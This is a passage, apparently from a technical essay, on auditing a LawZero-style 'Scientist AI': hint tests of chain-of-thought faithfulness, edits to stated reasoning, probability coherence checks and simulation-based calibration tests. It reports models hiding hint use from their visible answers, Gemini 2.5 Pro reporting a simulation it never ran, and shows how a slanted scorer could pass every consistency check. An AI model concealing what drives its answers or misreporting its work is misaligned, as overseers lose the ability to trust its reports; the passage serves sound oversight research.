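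Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and the same six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. One type said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases that Young could assess from the text. According to an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 35.5% for hints about an earlier conversation and 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

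These figures are higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that reasoning has become more faithful. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, rose from 39% to 74.8%, and Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6%. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

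Using a rough keyword count, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers that users read. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. An auditor should therefore ask for the full reasoning record as well as the explanation that comes with the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint that the water is to blame might lead a model to look for evidence about the water, and that evidence might then determine its answer. A model can also mention a hint in reasoning that otherwise has no effect on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gave hints to a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, and found that most of its chains of thought contained no step with an important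 effect on the answer. Hint tests therefore work best alongside edits to the reasoning itself.

Forecasting models are closer to the Predictor, because they return probabilities. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a forecaster with 8 billion parameters questions and news articles, then removed one article at a time. In 460 cases, the removal changed the forecast by more than 0.05. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs with all the articles. Some of these forecast shifts may be due to chance, because each forecast was an average of only three runs. When the researchers inserted a misleading article instead, the model adopted the article's claim and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted it without citing it on only 2.5%.

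They also made a larger version of the forecaster answer without any reasoning. It gave the same answer as it did with reasoning on 67% of the test questions, with nearly the same confidence, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Close agreement between a Scientist AI's direct and averaged answers would therefore be weak evidence that the statements contribute anything. Other tasks may differ. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ordinary models were committed to a wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of responses, and the reasoning model in 12.4%.

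A statement's position can also affect whether editing it changes the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. An auditor who edited only the last few statements could wrongly conclude that none of the text affected the answer.

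### What a passed test leaves open

If a system responds correctly to all four edits, the officer knows that its prediction follows the theory in this case. But the network could be applying a false theory perfectly, and the theory's posterior of 0.71 may still be wrong. To find out what determined the 0.71, the officer has to edit the notes and ask for the posterior again, for instance after deleting "all day" from the first note.

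Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used edits of this kind to explain the behaviour of language models. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names were an important cause, but the result doesn't show how the network used them. The researchers excluded unstable cases from their main evaluation, such as a story whose protagonist changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt.

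In one study, three tools that read a network's internal activity did not help an AI predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Sarfati and colleagues had more success with a *probe*, a small classifier that they trained on internal activity to estimate whether a forecast was correct. When they edited the prompt, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. But they applied the probe both before and after each edit, whereas the tools in the other study had to work from the original text alone. For now, auditors can use such tools to supplement edits but not to replace them.

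The number of edits limits the conclusion too. If 30 randomly chosen edits all get the right response, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because a system with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 30. Testing one statement at a time can also miss statements that matter. A burst main and a high bacteria count might each be enough to implicate the water, so deleting either one would change nothing. The auditor would have to delete both to see an effect, and 20 statements form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

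Editing the stated theory cannot test a direct answer, because the system produces no text to edit before answering. If it writes statements afterwards, editing them tests a different calculation from the one that produced the answer. The auditor therefore needs a log of whether the system answered directly or used the statements to reach its answer.

### LawZero's reply and its concession

Bengio and colleagues argue that training will discourage statements that don't affect the answer. The Predictor's probabilities for the statements feed into the averaged answer, and training adjusts those probabilities to improve the system's predictions. The stated reasoning therefore "must actually contribute to predictive accuracy", and the penalty for inconsistent probabilities reinforces this.

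In the earlier example with the burst main, a wrong probability for the burst makes the answer less accurate, so training has a reason to correct it. But suppose that the network ignores the statement and returns 0.23 whether or not the main burst, instead of 0.35 if it did and 0.15 if it did not:

0.4 × 0.23 + 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.23

The statement is now idle, but the answer is as accurate as before. The numbers can also be consistent with one another, since they describe a town where burst mains have nothing to do with illness. The mistake appears only in answers to questions that specify whether a main burst. LawZero's training objective covers those questions too, so a perfectly trained Predictor would answer them correctly, but a real one may have learned from very few outbreaks that involved a burst main. The argument gives a good reason to expect fewer idle statements than in ordinary language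 models, but the edits are still necessary.

Somov and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can improve without its answers depending more on the text. When they trained Qwen3-8B to follow edited text, its fact-checking accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but the share of its answers that matched the text both before and after an edit fell from 31% to 29%. On the chemistry task, the same kind of training raised this share from 52% to 73%. LawZero's method is different, so these results show only that developers should measure dependence separately from accuracy.

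Bengio and colleagues also concede that their design does not fully solve the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, posed by Christiano and colleagues in 2021, which is how to ensure that a network's answers reflect what it has computed internally. Stating latent variables in ordinary language helps only with information that the network can put into words. In the most worrying case, a network would give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would take a coordinated pattern of errors, which their training is unlikely to produce. But an unstated association with one phrase in a case note could distort the posterior without any such coordination.

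Bengio (2025) argued in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computation, he said, the system might fail to report something it knows, but people could trust the answers it gives with high confidence. A guardrail could then block any action whose safety is uncertain. This would protect people from what the system leaves unsaid as long as its confident answers are reliable, which is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data and computation.

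When asked what might be difficult, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that a latent variable's meaning would drift away from its wording. He suggested tests that compare the variable's meaning with how an ordinary language model would interpret the wording. Suppose that "on the contaminated main" came to mean "on a street with many cases". The network could still give plausible answers after all four edits, because mostly the same streets fit both descriptions. To discover the drift, the officer would have to ask about streets that fit only one description, such as one on the contaminated main where everybody drinks bottled water.

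## Checking the probabilities against one another

A network can follow a stated theory faithfully and still give that theory the wrong probability. In a real outbreak the officer doesn't know the right probability, but can ask the network several related questions and check whether the probabilities it gives could all be right at once.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this method for models whose answers people cannot verify. The auditor asks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but does not show which one.

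### The rules and one violation

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For any statements A and B, these laws include:

- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- Paraphrase: P(A) = P(A′), if A′ means the same as A
- Consequence: P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B
- Conjunction: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)
- Disjunction: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- Bayes' rule: P(A|B) × P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A)
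- Expected posterior: P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

Let A be "the pump at the waterworks failed" and B "the tap water was contaminated". The scorer gives A a probability of 0.6, and gives B a probability of 0.7 if A is true. The probability of both should then be 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, but the scorer gives 0.5. The officer can't tell which number to correct, because lowering 0.5 to 0.42, raising 0.6 to about 0.71, or raising 0.7 to about 0.83 would each make the numbers consistent.

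A bookmaker who used these numbers as prices would be certain to lose money. A gambler could bet 42 cents on A, collect 70 cents if A is true, and bet the 70 cents on B to win a dollar. The gambler could also sell the bookmaker a one-dollar bet on "A and B" for 50 cents. If A and B are both true, the gambler wins a dollar and owes a dollar; otherwise, neither dollar is paid. The gambler keeps 8 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

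Under the expected-posterior rule, nobody can expect new evidence to raise a probability on average. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to find bacteria in the water or not, and the water theory's posterior would be 0.90 if it does and 0.52 if it doesn't. The probability before the test should be the average, 0.71. A scorer that returned 0.71 today, 0.90 after a positive result and 0.80 after a negative one would be incoherent, because both results would raise the probability.

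Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of a violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee against a certain kind of automated bookmaker. If a statement has probability p and its negation has probability q, the profit is

−2 log [ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

The measure is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and they use that value as the threshold for failing a test. It is about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, even though each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, which suits a guardrail because risks of 0.01 and 0.11 call for very different precautions.

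### What the tests have found

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs were already far stronger than people. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning. When they did this to 200,000 positions, Leela Chess Zero's evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In a related experiment, letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A system that is excellent on average can therefore still make rare, large errors that a beginner could recognise.

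They also tested two OpenAI models of the time on questions about future events. The table shows how often a violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, they prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
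| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt improved consistency on negation but not on the other two rules. Violation rates for Bayes' rule are high partly because the measure takes the square root of the difference between the rule's two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation. Chance variation explains little of the paraphrase result. When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, they got less than 20% as many strong violations as with paraphrases.

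Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024 or earlier. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed 58% of negation tests and 41% of conjunction tests. Forecasters that violated the conjunction rule less tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes. The correlation was 0.92 on these questions and 0.71 on questions that a model wrote from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively.

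Part of the reason may be that some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question obeys every rule in the list above except conjunction, which it breaks because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The correlations come from a small group of forecasters, though, and stronger models may be better at both tasks.

### Updating on evidence

An auditor of a Scientist AI will care most about rules that involve evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of accompanying text and asked how confident they were in their answers. A correct explanation raised GPT-4o's average confidence on science questions from 0.925 to 0.986, as it should. A passage about a different question lowered it from 0.925 to 0.861, although irrelevant evidence should change nothing. On school mathematics,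 an explanation with false steps raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. This is a loose test of Bayes' rule, because a model may change its answer when it sees the text, and the two confidence figures then refer to different claims. It is still a poor sign if an irrelevant case note can change a scorer's probabilities.

More recent models do better under some conditions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books. When each question had its own chat, the violation rate exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were in one chat, only 10% of scenarios produced a Dutch book for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model.

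They consider the single-chat result good enough for scientific work in which a model receives all the evidence in one conversation. For an audit, separate chats are the better test, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones fit by simple arithmetic, even if the first was a poor guess. LawZero's Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so using it would be like opening a new chat for each query.

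Filbry and colleagues also tested updating in an invented world of proteins, where the prompt supplied the prior and all the likelihood formulas. In one example, the correct posterior for the leading protein was 0.967. Gemma-4-31B returned 0.643 when it had to answer at once and 0.967 when it could reason first. A harder version required a simulation. Without code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it had not run and gave 0.847 to a protein whose posterior was 0.261. With Python, it wrote a correct program and returned 0.266.

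The results are impressive, but the prompt contained every likelihood. With a doctor's free-text note, the network would have to estimate the likelihood itself. In a second task, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, the researchers compared each model's posterior with the one implied by its own likelihoods. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B's posteriors stayed mostly consistent with its likelihoods for up to ten questions.

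Longer sequences may be harder, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates agree less and less with Bayes' rule as an interaction goes on. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models deviated from Bayesian updating even when instructed to follow it.

A model's own answers can also shift its probabilities. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its previous answers visible. By a version of the expected-posterior rule, the average probability of each option should stay constant, but the averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An officer who pastes the system's earlier conclusions into a new question could cause a similar drift.

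### Choosing which rules to test

A thousand statements have 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and each statement can be paraphrased in many ways. Even testing every pair would miss some contradictions. Suppose the scorer gives the water, the food and person-to-person infection a probability of 0.5 each, and gives any two of them together a probability of zero. Each pair passes the test, because its probabilities add up to 1, but the three probabilities add up to 1.5, which is impossible for causes that exclude one another.

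Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate 2,000 candidate combinations of questions by how relevant the questions in each were to one another, and kept the best 200 for each rule. This avoids odd questions, such as what a space company will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. A second check by a language model removed sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. Without that check, a bad paraphrase could make a coherent scorer look incoherent.

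Random selection can miss the worst failures. For chess, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies, and found up to nine times as many large failures as random search did. They also tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact in a case rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact that received the most attention from the model reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

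For the outbreak, the auditor could reasonably start with the statements that most affect the household's risk and search for wordings that break the conjunction rule. The auditor should also keep some types of test secret from the developer. Otherwise the developer could train the network to pass only the tests it knows about, much as GPT-4 improved on negation but not on Bayes' rule.

### LawZero's argument from consistency

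Bengio and colleagues rely on coherence to prevent misleading explanations. They argue that if a plausible explanation doesn't support its conclusion, its probabilities must contradict one another. Training minimises an error measure J, which is zero only if the Predictor matches the Bayesian posterior on every query. Since the posterior is coherent, any contradiction makes J positive.

Suppose an explanation for the household says that a main burst on Sunday, with probability 0.9. The household's risk is 0.35 if it did and 0.15 if it didn't, yet the system concludes that the risk is only 0.05. The stated numbers imply

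0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.33

so the explanation and the conclusion cannot both be right, and training would penalise the Predictor for the mismatch.

The size of the penalty is less certain. J is an average over training queries, so a contradiction that affects one query in a million adds very little to it. Bengio and colleagues also state what J must achieve but give no formula that engineers could compute. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a system of this size.

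The word "must" is also too strong, because an idle statement doesn't break any rule of coherence. For example, a system can coherently put the risk at 0.05 whether or not a main has burst. Only the requirement of accuracy counts against such a statement.

### Why the choice of statements should not matter

Coherence does give a strong guarantee about the Explainer, which chooses the statements the Predictor averages over. Let x be the case notes, y the conclusion that the household will have a case, and z any statement the Explainer might propose. For a coherent Predictor Q, the conjunction rule turns each product in the average into the probability of a conjunction:

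Q(z|x) × Q(y|z, x) + Q(not z|x) × Q(y|not z, x)

= Q(y and z|x) + Q(y and not z|x)

= Q(y|x)

The last line no longer contains z. This is the law of total probability, and it works the same way for any number of statements, with one term for each combination of true and false.

With the burst main, the average was 0.23. Suppose the Explainer had instead proposed "the household boils its water", with a probability of 0.3, and the risk is 0.02 if it does and 0.32 if it doesn't. The average is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.32, which is again 0.23. So an Explainer biased toward proposing burst mains could not shift the answer, apart from chance variation in the sampling. With 100 random draws for the burst main, that variation has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The guarantee holds only if the Predictor receives the notes at every step and evaluates each statement both as true and as false.

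The Explainer's choice of statements therefore affects the answer only where the Predictor's probabilities are incoherent. One of the Explainer's purposes is to improve on the Predictor's direct answer, but averaging can do this only in those same cases. So wherever the Explainer makes an answer more accurate, a different choice of statements could have changed that answer.

An auditor can measure this by running the same question with several sets of statements. If the averages are 0.18, 0.23 and 0.31, and a guardrail blocks actions above 0.20, then whether the action goes ahead depends on which statements were used. Potash found gaps of up to 0.37 in log-odds in current models, enough to turn a risk of 0.18 into 0.24. If the averages agree, the explanation becomes less informative in another way, because statements about burst mains and statements about boiled water both lead to 0.23, and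 neither set can be called the reason for it.

### A slanted scorer can pass every test

Imagine a list of every possible world, in which each world settles the truth of every statement. A coherent scorer gives each world ω a probability P(ω), and these add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total for the worlds in which it is true. Now multiply each world's probability by some positive number w(ω), and divide by the new total so that the results again add up to 1:

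P′(ω) = w(ω) × P(ω) / Z, where Z = Σ w(ω) × P(ω)

The new numbers are positive and add up to 1, so they also form a probability distribution. A scorer that calculates every answer from P′, with P′(A|B) defined as P′(A and B) / P′(B), obeys all the rules in the list, because the rules follow from these facts alone. This holds for any w, however biased. Statements that were certain under P remain certain under P′, so checking the scorer against recorded facts to which it assigns probability 1 would not expose the change.

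In the outbreak example, let w be 10 for every world in which the food is to blame and 1 for every world in which the water is. The odds for the water fall from 2.4 to 1 to 0.24 to 1, which is a probability of 0.19. The household's risk is still 0.30 under the water theory and 0.05 under the food theory, so the answer becomes

0.19 × 0.30 + 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.10

instead of 0.23. The officer could test negations, paraphrases and conjunctions for years without finding a violation, and changing the Explainer's statements would always give 0.10 as well.

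This weakens one of LawZero's arguments. Bengio and colleagues expect a Predictor that steers towards harm to conflict with the constraints from paraphrase, entailment and contradiction. But suppose the correct probability of harm is 0.20, and a slant divides the weight of every harmful world by 100. The Predictor then gives a probability of 0.0025, and all its answers about harm are still consistent with one another. Their safety theorem depends on a different claim, that training is unlikely to produce the many coordinated errors a catastrophe would need. The proof doesn't refute that claim, but it shows that a single change in weighting can produce many coordinated errors.

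Coherence tests can catch some biased updates. A scorer that raises the probability of the water theory after every note breaks the expected-posterior rule, but one that merely overrates the phrase "tap water" need not break it. Suppose half of all notes mention tap water under either theory, but the scorer puts the share at 52.5% if the water is to blame. The probability of the water theory then rises slightly after a note with the phrase and falls slightly after one without it, and the average posterior equals the prior. In a town where 100 notes happen to mention tap water, the odds for the water theory would still be too high by a factor of about 130.

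Making a scorer more coherent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. Its forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. An auditor has to compare the probabilities with known outcomes to detect a slant like the one in the outbreak case.

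## Calibration and coverage tests for neural estimators

To compare probabilities with outcomes, an auditor needs many cases with known answers, and simulation can easily supply thousands of them. Astronomers, neuroscientists and other researchers already use simulated cases to test neural networks that do much the same job as the scorer in a Scientist AI.

### Learning a posterior from simulated pairs

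Many sciences use *simulators*, programs that take parameters θ and produce data x. An epidemic simulator might take an infection rate and produce a map of cases. Running it is easy, but inferring the infection rate from a map requires the likelihood P(x|θ). Computing this likelihood raises the marginalisation problem again, because it is a sum over every path the epidemic could have taken.

*Simulation-based inference* avoids the sum. Researchers draw θ from the prior, run the simulator to get x, repeat this thousands of times, and train a network on the (θ, x) pairs. The network can learn to output the posterior, the likelihood, or the ratio P(x|θ)/P(x), which gives the posterior when multiplied by the prior.

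The ratio method is the least obvious. A classifier sees equal numbers of real pairs and shuffled pairs, in which θ and x come from different runs, and learns to tell them apart. If it gives a pair a probability d of being real, then

P(x|θ) / P(x) = d / (1 − d)

so a d of 0.8 means that the data make this θ four times as probable as it was before.

This is exact only for a perfect classifier. A real one may have too few training examples or too small a network, and its posteriors will then be wrong in ways that no one can detect by inspecting them.

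### Ranking the true value

The standard test is *simulation-based calibration*, or SBC, from Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It is easiest to follow with a problem whose answer is known. Write N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Let the prior for θ be N(0, 1), and let the simulator return one number y from N(θ, 1). The prior and the observation are equally precise, so the true posterior is centred halfway between 0 and y and has half the variance:

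θ | y ~ N(y/2, 1/2)

Picking one true θ, simulating y, and checking whether the estimated posterior is near θ can mislead. Suppose that θ is 0 and y is 2.1. The correct posterior, N(1.05, 0.5), puts the true value 1.5 standard deviations from its centre. A faulty program that uses a variance of 10 for both the prior and the noise returns N(1.05, 5), which puts the true value only 0.5 standard deviations away, so the faulty program appears to have done better.

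SBC therefore uses many trials. In each one, the auditor:

1. draws a true value θ from the prior,
2. simulates data y from that θ,
3. draws a sample of values, say nine, from the estimated posterior for y,
4. counts how many of the nine are below the true value.

The count is the true value's *rank*, from 0 to 9. If the estimated posterior is exact, the true value and the nine draws come from the same distribution given y, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. Over many trials, each rank should occur about 10% of the time.

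The shape of the histogram helps identify what is wrong with the posteriors. If they are too narrow, the true value often lies outside all the draws, and the ranks pile up at 0 and 9. If they are too wide, the ranks bunch in the middle. If they are too low, the true value tends to have a high rank. According to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, reliable results typically require 1,000 to 10,000 simulations.

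### Coverage and random reference points

*Coverage* tests measure how often a reported region contains the true value. In the example, the correct 95% interval is y/2 ± 1.39, and over many simulations it contains θ 95% of the time. An estimator with the right centre but half the right standard deviation gives y/2 ± 0.69, which contains θ 67% of the time. This rate, averaged over all simulated data, is the *expected coverage*.

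With several parameters, there are many ways to choose a region that holds 95% of the probability. Researchers usually take the smallest one, the *highest-posterior-density* region. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a bias that coverage tests using these regions cannot detect. The bias grows with the true value's distance from the centre of the range, and the tests miss it because its effects on coverage cancel out.

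Their alternative is TARP, short for "tests of accuracy with random points". For each simulation, the auditor picks a reference point in parameter space and finds the fraction of posterior draws that are closer to it than the true value is. For an exact posterior, this fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. TARP detected the constructed bias. It also works with many parameters, and in one test it distinguished exact from slightly biased reconstructions of galaxy images with 256 pixels.

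Lemos and colleagues proved that an estimator must be exact if it passes the test for every way of choosing the reference points, provided that the distributions are continuous and the estimator doesn't rule out anything possible. These ways must include choosing points that depend on the data.

### An estimator that ignores the data

An estimator that returns the prior, N(0, 1), for every y has learned nothing. For y = 2, the true posterior is N(1, 1/2), which gives a 92% probability that θ is positive, but this estimator gives 50%.

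An estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior, N(0, 1), still passes simulation-based calibration (SBC). The true value and the estimator's nine draws all come from N(0, 1), so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The estimator also passes the coverage test, because its 95% interval is always −1.96 to 1.96, which contains 95% of the values drawn from the prior. More simulations will not reveal the flaw, because the ranks are exactly uniform and the coverage is exactly 95%.

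The auditor can see the fault by separating the cases by the sign of y. When y is positive, the true value tends to be high, and it exceeds a draw from the estimator two-thirds of the time. When y is negative, it does so one-third of the time. The two errors cancel when all the cases are combined.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, used this observation to repair the test. They rank a quantity that depends on both the parameter and the data, rather than the parameter alone, and they recommend using the likelihood. Here the likelihood P(y|θ) is higher the closer θ is to y. The true value produced y, so it is usually closer to y than an unrelated value is.

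| Comparison of the true value with one draw | Exact posterior | Estimator that returns the prior |
|---|---|---|
| True value is higher, all data | 50% | 50% |
| True value is higher, y above 0 | 50% | 67% |
| True value is higher, y below 0 | 50% | 33% |
| True value has the higher likelihood | 50% | 70% |

In a similar example with two parameters, ranking the likelihood revealed the fault after a few simulations. Similarly, Lemos and colleagues found that an estimator that returns the prior passes TARP if the reference points are random, but fails if each point depends on the first observation. In the example with a single y, placing the reference point at y makes TARP equivalent to ranking the likelihood, since both measure closeness to y.

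An exact posterior passes the test with any test quantity, so an auditor who cannot calculate the likelihood can use a rough approximation to it without causing false alarms. A poor choice of test quantity only makes the test less sensitive.

An estimator that ignores only some of the data is harder to detect. When an estimator ignored one of three data points, Modrák and colleagues needed about 20 simulations to detect the fault reliably. When it ignored one of 20, the likelihood of all the data still showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. To detect a scorer that overlooks one case note in twenty, an auditor should therefore test each note separately, and expect about one in twenty tests to fail at the usual 5% level even if the scorer is correct.

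### Testing the posterior for one observation

All these tests average over simulated datasets, but the health officer has one dataset and wants to know whether its posterior is right.

Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, address this with a classifier. For each simulated dataset, the auditor makes two pairs, one with the true parameter and one with a draw from the estimated posterior, and trains a classifier to tell which is which. If p is the true posterior density and q the estimated one, an ideal classifier gives the first kind of pair a probability of

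d(θ, x) = p(θ|x) / [ p(θ|x) + q(θ|x) ]

If the estimate is exact, d is one half everywhere. To check this for the observation that matters, the auditor can put in that observation, draw many values of θ from the estimated posterior, and measure how far d is from one half.

For the estimator that returns the prior, with y = 2, d is 0.70 at θ = 1 and 0.04 at θ = −1. The officer would learn that the estimate is wrong for this observation and that it gives far too much weight to negative values of θ. The test requires only simulations, not the true posterior.

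The guarantee assumes an ideal classifier and unlimited data, and Linhart and colleagues note that neither exists in practice. They retrain the classifier on shuffled labels to measure how far d deviates by chance. This controls false alarms, but a bad posterior will still pass if the classifier cannot distinguish it from the true one. The risk is greatest for unusual observations, because the classifier was trained on few similar cases.

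Another approach is to simulate only cases that resemble the real one. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) draw the test parameters from the posterior for the observed data instead of from the prior. They then simulate further data and check the posterior given both datasets. They applied this method to a neuroscience model with a neural estimator. It focuses the test on values of θ that are plausible given the observed data, but if the posterior is badly wrong, the test will focus on the wrong values.

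### Overconfidence, and passes that hid a problem

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues ran the first large coverage study of these methods in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021). They tested neural and older methods on seven problems, including colliding black holes and a spreading infection, with 1,024 to 131,072 training simulations. Every method was overconfident in at least one setting. Using more simulations generally helped but did not guarantee that a method would avoid overconfidence.

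Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than using a single network, though some of the averages were still overconfident. The study also found that amortised methods are easier to test. Once trained, the network can estimate a posterior for a new dataset with little computation, so researchers can check it on thousands of simulated datasets. Other methods have to repeat the whole procedure for each one.

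The researchers argued that science needs cautious posteriors more than exact ones, because a region that is too small may exclude the true value, while one that is too large only fails to exclude some wrong values. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats the argument and calls perfect posteriors an unfeasible goal.

Recent estimators do better on the standard tests. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) describes an estimator that passes both SBC and TARP, with barely noticeable overconfidence. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes a method closer to a system that proposes theories, because it chooses a model as well as its parameters. In 200 test cases with a damped oscillator, the method's intervals contained the true values slightly less often than they should have.

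However, passing these tests may mean less than it seems to. In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) estimated a number that describes the pattern of density variations in the early universe. They trained a network on 800 simulated universes in which this number ranged from −300 to 300, and the network passed SBC and TARP. They then tested it on 1,000 universes in which the number was always 0 and compared its posteriors with those from an explicit likelihood formula.

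The two methods agreed closely on the centre of each posterior when they used the simplest summary of the data, the power spectrum, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.48 for the width and −0.18 for a measure of the tails. When the network also received a second summary, its posteriors were often too wide, sometimes wider than with either summary alone. Extra information should not usually make an estimate less certain, so the network was evidently not using all of it.

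The formula is an approximation, and Alokda and colleagues consider it reliable only for the power spectrum. But the differences in width and tails appeared even there. The network had passed SBC and TARP, but those tests showed only that it was right on average across all the simulated universes, not that it was right for the single universe an astronomer observes.

### When the simulator is wrong

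All these tests treat the simulator as correct. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains that the tests can reveal that a network is badly trained, but not that the simulator differs from the real world.

In the example with one observation, suppose that the real measuring instrument reads 2 units too high and the simulator does not include this fault. A network that has learned N(y/2, 1/2) perfectly will pass SBC, TARP and L-C2ST, with or without data-dependent quantities. But on real data, its 95% intervals will contain the true value only 71% of the time.

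When the model is wrong, inference with an exact likelihood still settles on the parameters that bring the model closest to reality. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls this outcome "wrong-yet-interpretable". A neural estimator may also receive data unlike anything in its training set. It then has to extrapolate, and *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) warns that this often gives overconfident or misleading posteriors.

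*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, in a two-dimensional test problem, two neural methods became less accurate as the simulator departed from the truth, and that a wrong prior did more damage than a wrong likelihood. One remedy is to add an error term to the simulator's output and infer its size along with the parameters. If the inferred error is far from zero, something in the simulator does not fit the data. The more general remedy, discussed in the next section, is to check a model's predictions against the observed data.

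### Simulating outbreaks from written theories

An auditor could run a similar test on theories in words. For each simulated outbreak, the auditor tosses a coin to choose between the water theory and the food theory, has a simulator write three case notes for an outbreak of that kind, and gives the scorer the notes without the cause. With only two theories, ranks take too few values to be informative, so the auditor groups the outbreaks by the posterior probability the scorer assigns to the water theory. Where that probability is 0.71, water should be the cause in 71% of the outbreaks.

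Finding something to generate the notes is difficult. A language model is the obvious choice, but if the same network generates and scores the notes, the test measures only the network's self-consistency.

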